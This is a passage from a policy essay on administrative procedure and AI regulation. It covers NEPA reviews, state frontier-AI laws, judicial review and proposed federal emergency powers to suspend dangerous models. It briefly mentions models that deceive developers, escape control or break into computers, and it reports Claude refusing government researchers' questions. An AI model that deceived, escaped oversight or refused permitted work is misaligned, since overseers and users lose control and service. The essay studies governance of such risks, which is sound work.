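It is much harder to measure what agencies would have done without the law. Officials may drop a bad proposal because they do not want to describe it in public, which leaves no statement to study. GAO reported in 2014 that most agencies do not routinely track how many reviews they carry out or what they cost, and that descriptions of the benefits are mostly qualitative. The Energy Department did track costs, and its median payment to contractors for a full statement was $1.4 million.

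It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the law causes. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors regulation, concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late, which fits CEQ's warning about pauses. The law can still add to a delay that has another cause. For example, a project that would have been two years late for lack of money can be three years late with a lawsuit.

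### Seven County and the new regulations

In the past two years the Supreme Court and the Trump administration have made NEPA much less demanding. The Court's case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal board that licenses railways wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages on building and running the line. The railway's stated purpose was to increase oil production, but the statement did not fully analyze the extra drilling that the line would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court threw out the approval for that and other reasons.

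The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8 to 0. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, separate two parts of the decision. An agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, or that it has no power to regulate. Judges must also defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far its analysis should go, how long the statement should be and which alternatives to include. The three liberal justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board had no authority to reject the railway over what its trains would carry.

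*One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by the law firm WilmerHale of dozens of later decisions, found that agencies had won more than 80 percent of the cases. The Forest Service lost one case because its maps were too vague for the public to comment on, and another because it had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that only one option could meet it. Even when judges found a fault, they often let the project go ahead while the agency corrected its analysis.

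The administration cut the regulations at the same time. In February 2025, CEQ issued an interim rule withdrawing all of its NEPA rules, which had guided other agencies since 1978, and it confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026) reports that the Interior Department rescinded more than 80 percent of its NEPA rules in February 2026 and moved its policies to an online handbook. Officials can generally revise a handbook without notice and comment. Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* reports that the department also lets permit applicants write the reviews of their own projects. In 2025 the department introduced an emergency procedure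 for energy projects that allows 28 days for a full impact statement. Congress added a faster process for applicants who pay a fee. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would write the Court's deference into the statute.

The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) quotes the chairman of CEQ celebrating the end of NEPA's "regulatory reign of terror". Kranz and Perls expect some projects to take longer because opponents who cannot comment will sue or protest instead. The first year of court decisions gives that prediction little support, but most of those cases concerned reviews written under the old rules, according to WilmerHale.

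These changes put Bagley's advice into practice in one area of law, but under a Republican administration. NEPA mostly delays permits, so an administration that wants more drilling benefits when agencies can grant them quickly.

NEPA would seldom apply to a decision about an AI model, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that it covers only changes to the physical environment and effects closely connected to them. NEPA can apply to a data center that needs a federal permit. Congress could pass a similar law for AI that required an agency to publish a full study before restricting or approving a model. If the study took as long as the median environmental statement did in 2024, the top model would change about sixteen times before the agency could act. If developers could release models without prior approval, people would be using the model during the study. Requiring such a study would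 repeat the worst feature of NEPA and protect only developers who wanted to avoid regulation.

### The documents that AI laws require

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to NEPA. It covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, so most frontier models would have come under it only when a company used them for such decisions. A company using a "high-risk" system would have had to write a yearly impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data and risk of discrimination, which the attorney general could ask to see. The Act also required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

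No company ever had to comply with Colorado's AI Act, because the state postponed it and then, on May 14, 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, replaced it with SB 26-189. The new law moves away from impact assessments and toward notices to consumers, explanations after an unfavorable decision, a right to correct data, and human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It also drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

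A critic of procedure could welcome part of this, since an explanation and a human reviewer are more useful to a rejected applicant than an assessment in a company's files. But the legislature also removed the duty to take reasonable care, which would have given the assessments a purpose. A company that found discrimination and ignored it could hardly have claimed to meet that duty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do to prevent one and how they protect the model's weights. They must follow the framework and, if they change it, publish the new version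 and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Private citizens cannot sue over the documents, but employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger.

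New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows much the same model and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to similar duties.

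| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who can sue over it | Whether a bad finding stops anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA statement | The agency, sometimes with the applicant | The public, other agencies and judges | People whom the project would harm | No, but a court can block a decision based on a poor analysis |
| Colorado impact assessment (2024 Act, never in force) | The company using the system | The company, and the attorney general on request | The attorney general | Not directly, though the company also had a duty to prevent discrimination |
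| California safety framework | The developer | The public, with some passages removed | The attorney general | Only if the developer's own framework requires it to stop |
| California incident report | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services | The attorney general, for failure to report | No |
| New York safety framework and incident reports | The developer | The public for frameworks, a state office for incidents | The attorney general | No, since the amendments |

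Ordinary opponents can sue over an environmental impact statement but not over an AI developer's safety framework. The threat of a lawsuit accounts for much of the impact statement's length, and lawsuits also let outsiders challenge a dishonest analysis. Because AI developers do not face that threat, they have less reason to write thousands of defensive pages. But a member of the public who finds a serious error in a safety framework can only complain to the state or the press.

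### Do these laws only protect paper?

As critics charge, the California law lets the state punish a company for failing to write or follow a document but not stop it from releasing a dangerous model. *Robertson* let the Forest Service approve the ski resort whatever the harm to deer, and a developer in California may likewise release a model despite an alarming assessment, unless its framework forbids that. The framework is binding, but the developer writes it. A company that promises to delay a model until it passes a particular test can break the law by releasing it early, so cautious lawyers have a reason to write vague promises, such as to "consider appropriate safeguards", that commit the company to almost nothing.

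In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high cyber capability. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A rule with a fixed test would have left less room for that argument. But without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct against.

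A company can also rewrite its promises. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development of more capable models if it could not make them adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. The new policy replaces the pledge with commitments to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk.

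Like Trump's worry about China, Anthropic's reason has some merit, but it is a reason for a law that binds every developer. The change also shows that a voluntary document guarantees little, because companies under competitive pressure are most likely to change a promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. The rewrite appears to have broken no law. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53. Even a change to that framework would have required only publication and an explanation.

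### What happened when other industries had to plan

Rules of this kind have a longer history outside AI. Scholars call them management-based rules because they require a company to plan and check how it controls a risk. Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that these rules suit cases where companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily measure the result they want. Frontier AI fits both conditions. For example, nobody can directly measure how close a model has come to causing a catastrophe.

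The best-known evaluation, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007), examined state laws on toxic chemicals. In the 1980s and 1990s, 14 states passed laws that encouraged or required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Factories generally did not have to carry out the plans. The study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some covered by these laws and some not. Covered plants cut their reported releases by roughly 30 percent more than other plants, and the difference lasted about six years. They were also more likely to change their production methods to use fewer toxic chemicals.

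This is good evidence that requiring a company to plan can change what it does even if nobody forces it to follow the plan. But the states that passed these laws may have differed from other states in other ways, and a comparison over time reduces that problem but cannot remove it. The factories also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals that they used above a certain quantity. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that as much as 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could reflect plants that had dropped below the reporting threshold and no longer appeared in the data.

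The comparison with AI has a further weakness. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, so managers who examine their own processes may find changes that benefit the company. An AI developer may also benefit from protecting its model weights, which are valuable property. It gains much less from preventing a stranger from building a pathogen with its model, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Planning is therefore likely to reduce the risk of stolen weights more than the risk of a pathogen.

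Food safety is a closer parallel, since contaminated food mainly harms the customer. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur, set limits for each of those points and keep records. Rose and colleagues (2002) found Salmonella on about 10 percent of chicken carcasses in the first three years of the new system, down from 20 percent before it. But the same regulation set limits on Salmonella, so the drop cannot be attributed to the planning alone. The department's inspectors worked in the plants and could check what employees actually did.

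Without such checks, a safety plan can hide a danger. In 2005 an E. coli outbreak in South Wales made 157 people ill, many of them schoolchildren, and killed a five-year-old boy. A butcher had used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat. He had a written safety plan, which inspectors had seen, but the public inquiry led by Hugh Pennington (2009) found that it did not describe how the business worked. Inspectors had trusted the documents too readily. A state office that reads an AI developer's framework but never examines its models would be in a similar position.

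This is the argument for the outside audits in Illinois, although audits have problems of their own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and these factories cut their pollution.

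The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Still, its lesson for AI is that an audit arranged by the developer may add little to a framework the developer wrote, and that a legislature can improve the audit considerably by deciding who picks and pays the auditor. But the Gujarat auditors had a particle limit to measure against, and auditors of catastrophic risk mostly lack anything so definite.

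### Information for later rules

Defenders of the AI laws can accept much of this and still argue that the documents are a first step. Legislators do not yet know which tests predict real danger, how often models escape their controls or what precautions cost. A fixed rule written now could lock in a bad test. Reports from developers would let a legislature or an agency write a better one later, and SB 53 partly provides for this. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports without naming the companies, and another state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions.

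The history of the pollution laws supports this reply. Bennear could evaluate the planning laws only because a separate 1986 federal law required factories across the country to report their releases of listed chemicals in pounds on a standard form. Researchers could use those numbers to compare plants with one another and across years. AI safety frameworks are not comparable because each developer chooses its own risk categories and thresholds. A legislator can learn from them what each company considers dangerous, but not which company's models are more dangerous.

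Incident reports are more promising, if the law defines incidents broadly enough. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, though the law separately covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and hurts nobody might fit neither category. Aviation regulators learn a lot from near misses, and the Massachusetts factories are an example of how a reporting threshold can hide what happens just below it. A short report on every serious breach of a model's limits would probably help the next legislature more than a much longer framework would.

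States may not have long to gather this information. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to publish safety information, write risk plans, report incidents and undergo review by independent organizations. Representative Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, says it would also move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. That could give the whole country a single reporting format. But if Congress overrode the state laws and the federal office then took years to write its reporting rule, the public would lose the documents it has now, with no replacement until the rule was final.

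## Judicial review

Agencies write long explanations of their rules and long impact statements largely because they expect to defend them in court. Bagley wants less judicial review, but his critics answer that a court may be the only body able to stop an official who acts on a grudge. The dispute matters most in an emergency, when the government wants to shut down a model that millions of people already use.

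### How judges test a decision

The leading case on the reasons an agency must give for its decisions is *State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit new cars with air bags or automatic seat belts. In 1981, under President Reagan, its highway safety agency dropped the order before it took effect. Officials explained that carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of their cars, and that many drivers would detach them. The Supreme Court found that the agency had not considered requiring air bags alone and had no good evidence about how many drivers would detach the belts. An agency has to connect the evidence to its choice, and it loses in court if it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that the evidence contradicts.

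Judges apply this test to the record, the material the agency had when it decided. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), government lawyers have not been able to defend a decision with reasons the agency thought of later. If Commerce adopted the imaginary 72-hour reporting rule, it would need documents written beforehand that explain why it chose 72 hours rather than a week.

Judges also decide whether the statute allows what the agency did. Under the doctrine of *Chevron* deference, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law from 1984 until *Loper Bright* (2024), a case about whether herring boats had to pay for the federal observers they carried. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may consider the agency's view. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term, and judges then check only that the agency stayed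 within its limits and reasoned well. A statute that tells the Commerce Department to define "severe risk," rather than leaving the term for judges to interpret, therefore gives the department room to revise the definition as models change.

### When companies sue, and what they win

Companies can usually challenge an agency's rule in court before the agency punishes them for breaking it. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), drug makers challenged a rule that made them print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label. The government argued that they could not sue until it enforced the rule. The Supreme Court let them sue at once, because the dispute was about the meaning of the law and the companies otherwise had to choose between expensive new labels and the risk of serious penalties.

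Challengers now usually go to court before a rule has bound anyone. As *Rulemaking's Missing Tier* (2011) describes, they typically file in a federal appeals court, and the panel that hears the case is almost always the only one to do so, which means three judges can decide the fate of a national rule. *Corner Post* (2024) added to the uncertainty by starting the six-year limit for many suits on the day a rule first harms the challenger. An AI company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2027.

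Bagley thinks judges should reconsider the presumption that companies can challenge a rule in court before an agency enforces it. If companies had to wait, some would comply and find the rule tolerable. The case for early review is strong where penalties are high. A developer facing the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day would not break a rule just to test it, so without early review a bad rule might never reach a judge.

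A court that finds a serious fault in a rule normally sets the whole rule aside. It can also send the rule back for repair and leave it in force meanwhile, after weighing how serious the fault is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. Bagley would like judges to do this more often. He also questioned nationwide injunctions, which the Supreme Court has since restricted. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) it held that judges generally may not block a policy for people who have not sued, but it did not decide whether they may cancel a rule for everyone under the APA.

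The one-in-three success rate that Bagley cites for challengers agrees with Richard Pierce's 2011 survey of earlier studies, which found that courts upheld agencies about 70 percent of the time. This does not mean that a third of all agency decisions are faulty, because challengers pick the cases they think they can win, and some of their victories are partial. Companies sue because even at these odds, a lawsuit can be worth far more than the legal fees. If a rule would cost a developer $300 million, a one-in-three chance of overturning it is worth about $100 million.

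### Why inaction is safer in court

A person who sues the government in federal court must show standing, which means a concrete injury that the government's conduct caused and a ruling could fix. A company that has to obey a rule nearly always has standing. People who want the government to regulate somebody else have much more trouble showing it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists said that federal projects abroad threatened endangered animals they hoped to see again. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had no definite plans to return. Someone who fears that a model will help a stranger make a pathogen would have a similar problem, since the danger to her is no greater than the danger to everyone else.

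Even a person with standing may be unable to get a court to review an agency's failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose for which it had never approved them. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The justices reasoned that an agency with limited staff has to choose among many possible cases, and that it does not coerce anyone by declining to act.

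These doctrines account for much of the bias toward inaction that Bagley describes, but they have exceptions, which weaken his argument somewhat. If Congress orders an agency to act by a certain date, a court can enforce the deadline. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) a state successfully challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. A statute can also overcome the *Heckler* presumption by telling the agency how to use its enforcement power. So Congress can make inaction reviewable, for example by requiring Commerce to answer a warning about a dangerous model within a week and give its reasons.

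### How auto safety moved from standards to recalls

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, is the best-known account of how lawsuits can affect a regulator. In 1966 Congress created a program to set safety standards for car design. It was based on the public health theory that drivers would always make mistakes, so cars should protect them in a crash. The agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued dozens of standards in its first eight years but very few important new ones in the following decade. It turned to recalls, which require carmakers to fix vehicles they have already sold.

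Mashaw and Harfst give the courts much of the responsibility. In 1972 an appeals court accepted the idea of requiring air bags but sent the standard back because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough for different laboratories to get the same results. In 1978 another court suspended the main requirements of a brake standard for heavy trucks after the new equipment proved unreliable on the road. The agency had to defend a standard by predicting how a technology would perform before companies had used it widely, but it could order a recall by showing only that a significant number of parts had failed. Judges were comfortable with that kind of evidence, which resembles what plaintiffs present in an ordinary lawsuit over a faulty product, and ruled that the agency did not have to identify the engineering flaw.

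Recalls were easier to win in court but, on this account, did less for safety. Defective parts cause only a small share of crashes, and many owners never bring their cars in. A standard protects everyone who buys the car, including bad drivers.

The most obvious objection to this history is that Congress also pushed the agency toward recalls. Drivers hated a 1970s device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their belts. In 1974 Congress banned the agency from requiring it and gave itself a veto over future air-bag rules. The same law strengthened recalls by making carmakers repair defects for free. An agency responding to Congress would have moved toward recalls even if it had won every court case. The agency also issued the easiest standards first, and later presidents wanted fewer standards.

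William Jordan made a different objection in a study published in 2000. He followed rules that the federal appeals court in Washington sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995 for poor reasoning, and found that in about 80 percent of the cases the agency still achieved its policy goals. This is good evidence that a rule can survive a loss in court. But Jordan could study only rules that agencies had issued, and Mashaw and Harfst's claim is largely about standards that NHTSA stopped trying to issue.

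The courts also helped safety in 1983, because without *State Farm* the Reagan administration's repeal would have stood. The department issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress required air bags by statute. Judges delayed air bags in 1972 but later helped to bring them back, so the history does not support abolishing review.

A rule requiring AI developers to keep a model below some score on a test of dangerous knowledge would be open to the same legal challenge as the crash-test rules, because a small change in the questions or in the tools given to the model can change the score. If judges demanded the repeatability they demanded of crash tests, the regulator might go back to ordering fixes after something had gone wrong. That would work reasonably well for a model that sometimes deletes a customer's files, but badly for one that helped someone start an epidemic.

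### Stopping a model that is already on sale

Two proposals in Congress describe what would happen if, two months after a model went on the market, an outside evaluator found a simple way to make it help with a biological weapon.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce act first. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to committee on July 23, and Trahan has been reworking it since, so these terms may change.

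The process would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The secretary needs only a preliminary determination and may issue the order before the department has produced its technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing that the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the secretary can choose the hearing officer.

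A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding. If nobody intervened, the provisional order and the first final order could keep the model off the market for 135 days. At the recent pace, the top model would change two or three times in that period. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

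The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines more loosely than ordinary usage would. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a present risk even if the harm could be years away. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide whether Congress meant that, since the bill does not tell Commerce to define the term.

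Anthropic's draft bill uses the same figures but reverses the order of events. The draft is private, and the public knows its terms from Politico's reporting and summaries such as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An evaluator registered with Commerce would have 72 hours to report the danger. Commerce would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. According to Business Today, the department could not shut a model down by itself even if it was sure of the risk, and neither could any other federal office.

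The government would also have fewer grounds to cite. Baker Botts lists only three sources of danger in the draft: a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model escaping its developer's control. A model that helped with nerve gas, or one that stole a billion dollars without hacking anything, would apparently not be covered. The draft also requires the harm itself to be near, while under the House bill it may be enough that the risk exists today.

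| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First move | The commerce secretary issues an order | Commerce asks a federal judge |
| What the government must show | At first a preliminary determination, later a written finding of a "present or impending" risk | A foreseeable, near-term risk from one of three sources |
| Classified evidence | No rule for the hearing or the court | No rule in the published accounts |
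| The model meanwhile | Suspended or restricted from the moment the order arrives | Apparently in use until a judge acts |

Classified evidence is a problem under both. The strongest proof that a model can help with a weapon may come from a classified test, or from intelligence about someone who is trying to use it. At the hearing under the House bill, the secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order, with no exception for secrets, although the bill lets the department send Congress a classified annex and black out parts of the orders it publishes. The secretary would have to either share the evidence, which is practical only if the developer has staff with security clearances, or leave it out and defend the order with a weaker case. Judges sometimes examine secret evidence privately, and the 2018 law on federal supply chains expressly allows this. A similar clause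 would help here, though a developer cannot easily rebut evidence it is not allowed to see.

Federal safety law already contains both designs. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. A workplace inspector who finds the same kind of danger in a factory has to ask a federal judge to intervene if the employer will not fix it. Going to a judge first need not take long, because ordinary federal rules let a judge issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Whether Anthropic's draft would leave that route open is an important detail for Congress to settle.

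The invented figures used earlier for the cost of delay help to compare letting the secretary act first with waiting for a judge to rule. An unsafe model did $10 billion of harm a month, and a safe one brought $0.1 billion of benefit. Suppose Commerce is right about half the models it tries to stop. If the model stays in use while a judge considers the request, the expected harm is about $1.2 billion if the ruling takes a week and about $170 million if it takes a day. Under the House bill, the expected loss from wrongly suspending a safe model for the full 45 days is $75 million. Letting the secretary act first has the lower expected loss in both cases, by a wide margin if the judge is slow.

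The comparison leaves out that businesses that depend on a model may lose far more than its ordinary monthly benefit when it disappears without warning. It also assumes that Commerce's mistakes are honest, although an official could use the power to punish a company. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Whether the weaker draft is worse depends partly on how much one trusts the secretary.

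Neither proposal can recall a model whose weights are public. An order under the House bill covers versions retrained from the suspended model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them, so it does not bind others who already have the weights.

The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows what happens with neither law in place. The company halted access on June 12 and restored it on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not limit Fable to US citizens, and that it worked with the government rather than challenge the controls in court. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, pointed out that the government had published neither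 the order nor its legal basis.

Both proposals try to prevent a repeat by ruling out other ways to restrict a model. The House bill makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other attempt. But the clause depends on the official's reason, so a letter that gave no public reason, or cited foreign access instead of catastrophe, might not be covered.

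### The "supply-chain risk" case

The strongest recent argument for judicial review comes from a dispute over what a developer may refuse to do. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 and wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, after talks broke down, President Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, "effective immediately". *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* points out a tension with another part of his post, which said that Anthropic would continue to serve the department for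 up to six months.

The formal determinations followed on March 3, under two different statutes. Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, less than a month after the announcement. It restored the position of February 27 but did not require the department to buy from Anthropic or prevent it from lawfully switching suppliers. On August 27 she ruled permanently for the company. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record "slim" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, taken away its business without first giving it a hearing, and violated both the statute and the APA. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the department could still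 lawfully choose a different vendor.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the government from the start. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the court refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation during the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of military purchasing during a conflict.

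On September 25 the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, and that it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favor because national security was involved. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable whether or not Anthropic meant any harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious purpose.

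The department had a real concern, since a military that relies on a model needs to know when it will refuse. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that the company had already resolved the refusals. The court accepted instead that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, a test that most software suppliers could fail.

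On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling therefore stands for now, which leaves one of the two designations in place.

The steps the government left out were modest. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former national security officials supporting a rehearing. They wrote that a proper designation requires an agency to identify a specific threat, assess the consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasons before it acts. They argued that the Pentagon announced its conclusion first and found the justification afterwards. The 2018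 law behind the second designation also normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond, with an exception for urgent security needs.

All of these are procedures in Bagley's sense, but they would have taken weeks at most and would not have required anyone to answer a million comments. His complaint about lawyers who defend every procedure does not apply to a rule that an agency must hear a company before banning its customers from dealing with it. The early injunction also shows that a judge can act quickly when the facts are few.

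The courts protected less than Anthropic asked for. Lin's injunction stopped the government from using its power over contractors to punish a company for its opinions, and it blocked a ban that reached business unrelated to the military. No court held that the government had to keep a supplier it distrusted. The Washington ruling is a warning against relying on judges to police AI emergencies, because an order to suspend a dangerous model would almost always rest on national security, where judges defer most.

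The FRONTIER Act would weaken that protection when a company needs it most. No court could review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. An official could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never defend it to a judge. The bill would stop the secretary from repeating the order on the same facts, but a smaller developer could be badly hurt by six weeks without its main product. Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the announcement, sooner than a 45-day order would expire.

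The bill still lets courts hear a claim that the emergency section, or "the structure or authority of the Secretary", violates the Constitution. That wording fits a claim that Congress had no right to pass the law much better than a claim that the secretary used a valid law to punish criticism. Judges usually expect Congress to say very clearly that it is barring constitutional claims, so they might hear the second claim anyway, after weeks of argument about whether they could.

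Congress could fix this without giving up the speed that makes the House bill attractive. A provisional order could still take effect at once, and Congress could let a judge in Washington review it within, say, ten days. The government would have to show its evidence early, but the model would stay suspended during the review.

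## Rules that set outcomes

An emergency order is easier to defend in court if the developer has broken a clear rule, and the clearest rules set a result and let the company decide how to reach it. Such rules also fit Bagley's wish to judge government by what it achieves. Officials would check what a model did instead of reading a safety framework. But an outcome rule works only if someone can measure the outcome, and nobody can yet do that well for the worst things an AI model might do.

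### Design, management and outcome

Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the part of a company's work they control. A design rule controls what the company installs or does. For example, a government could order every diesel car to carry a particular filter. A management-based rule controls how the company plans. US officials wrote such a rule for companies that handle dangerous chemicals after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. The companies must work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and arrange an audit every three years.

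An outcome rule controls the result. The standard example is a limit on a car's tailpipe emissions, which the carmaker can meet by changing the fuel mixture, making the car lighter or adding equipment. Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all encouraged agencies to write rules this way, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). Companies know their products better than officials do, so they can often find a cheaper way to get the same result.

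Each kind of rule has a version for frontier AI. A design rule might require developers to test models for dangerous skills only on offline computers. California's rule on safety frameworks is management-based. An outcome rule might forbid the release of a model that gives real help toward a biological weapon in more than one attempt in 100.

### When an outcome rule works

Coglianese and Lazer expect outcome rules to work when the government can measure the result, or something closely tied to it, accurately and at low cost. For instance, officials can calculate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, so they can limit emissions without putting a detector on every chimney. Design rules work when companies operate in similar ways and their technology changes slowly. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules mainly for the remaining cases.

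Officials also have to see the result early enough to prevent or correct the harm, and they have to know which company caused it. A limit on tailpipe emissions appears to meet every condition, since a laboratory can test a car before anyone buys it and the maker's name is on the car.

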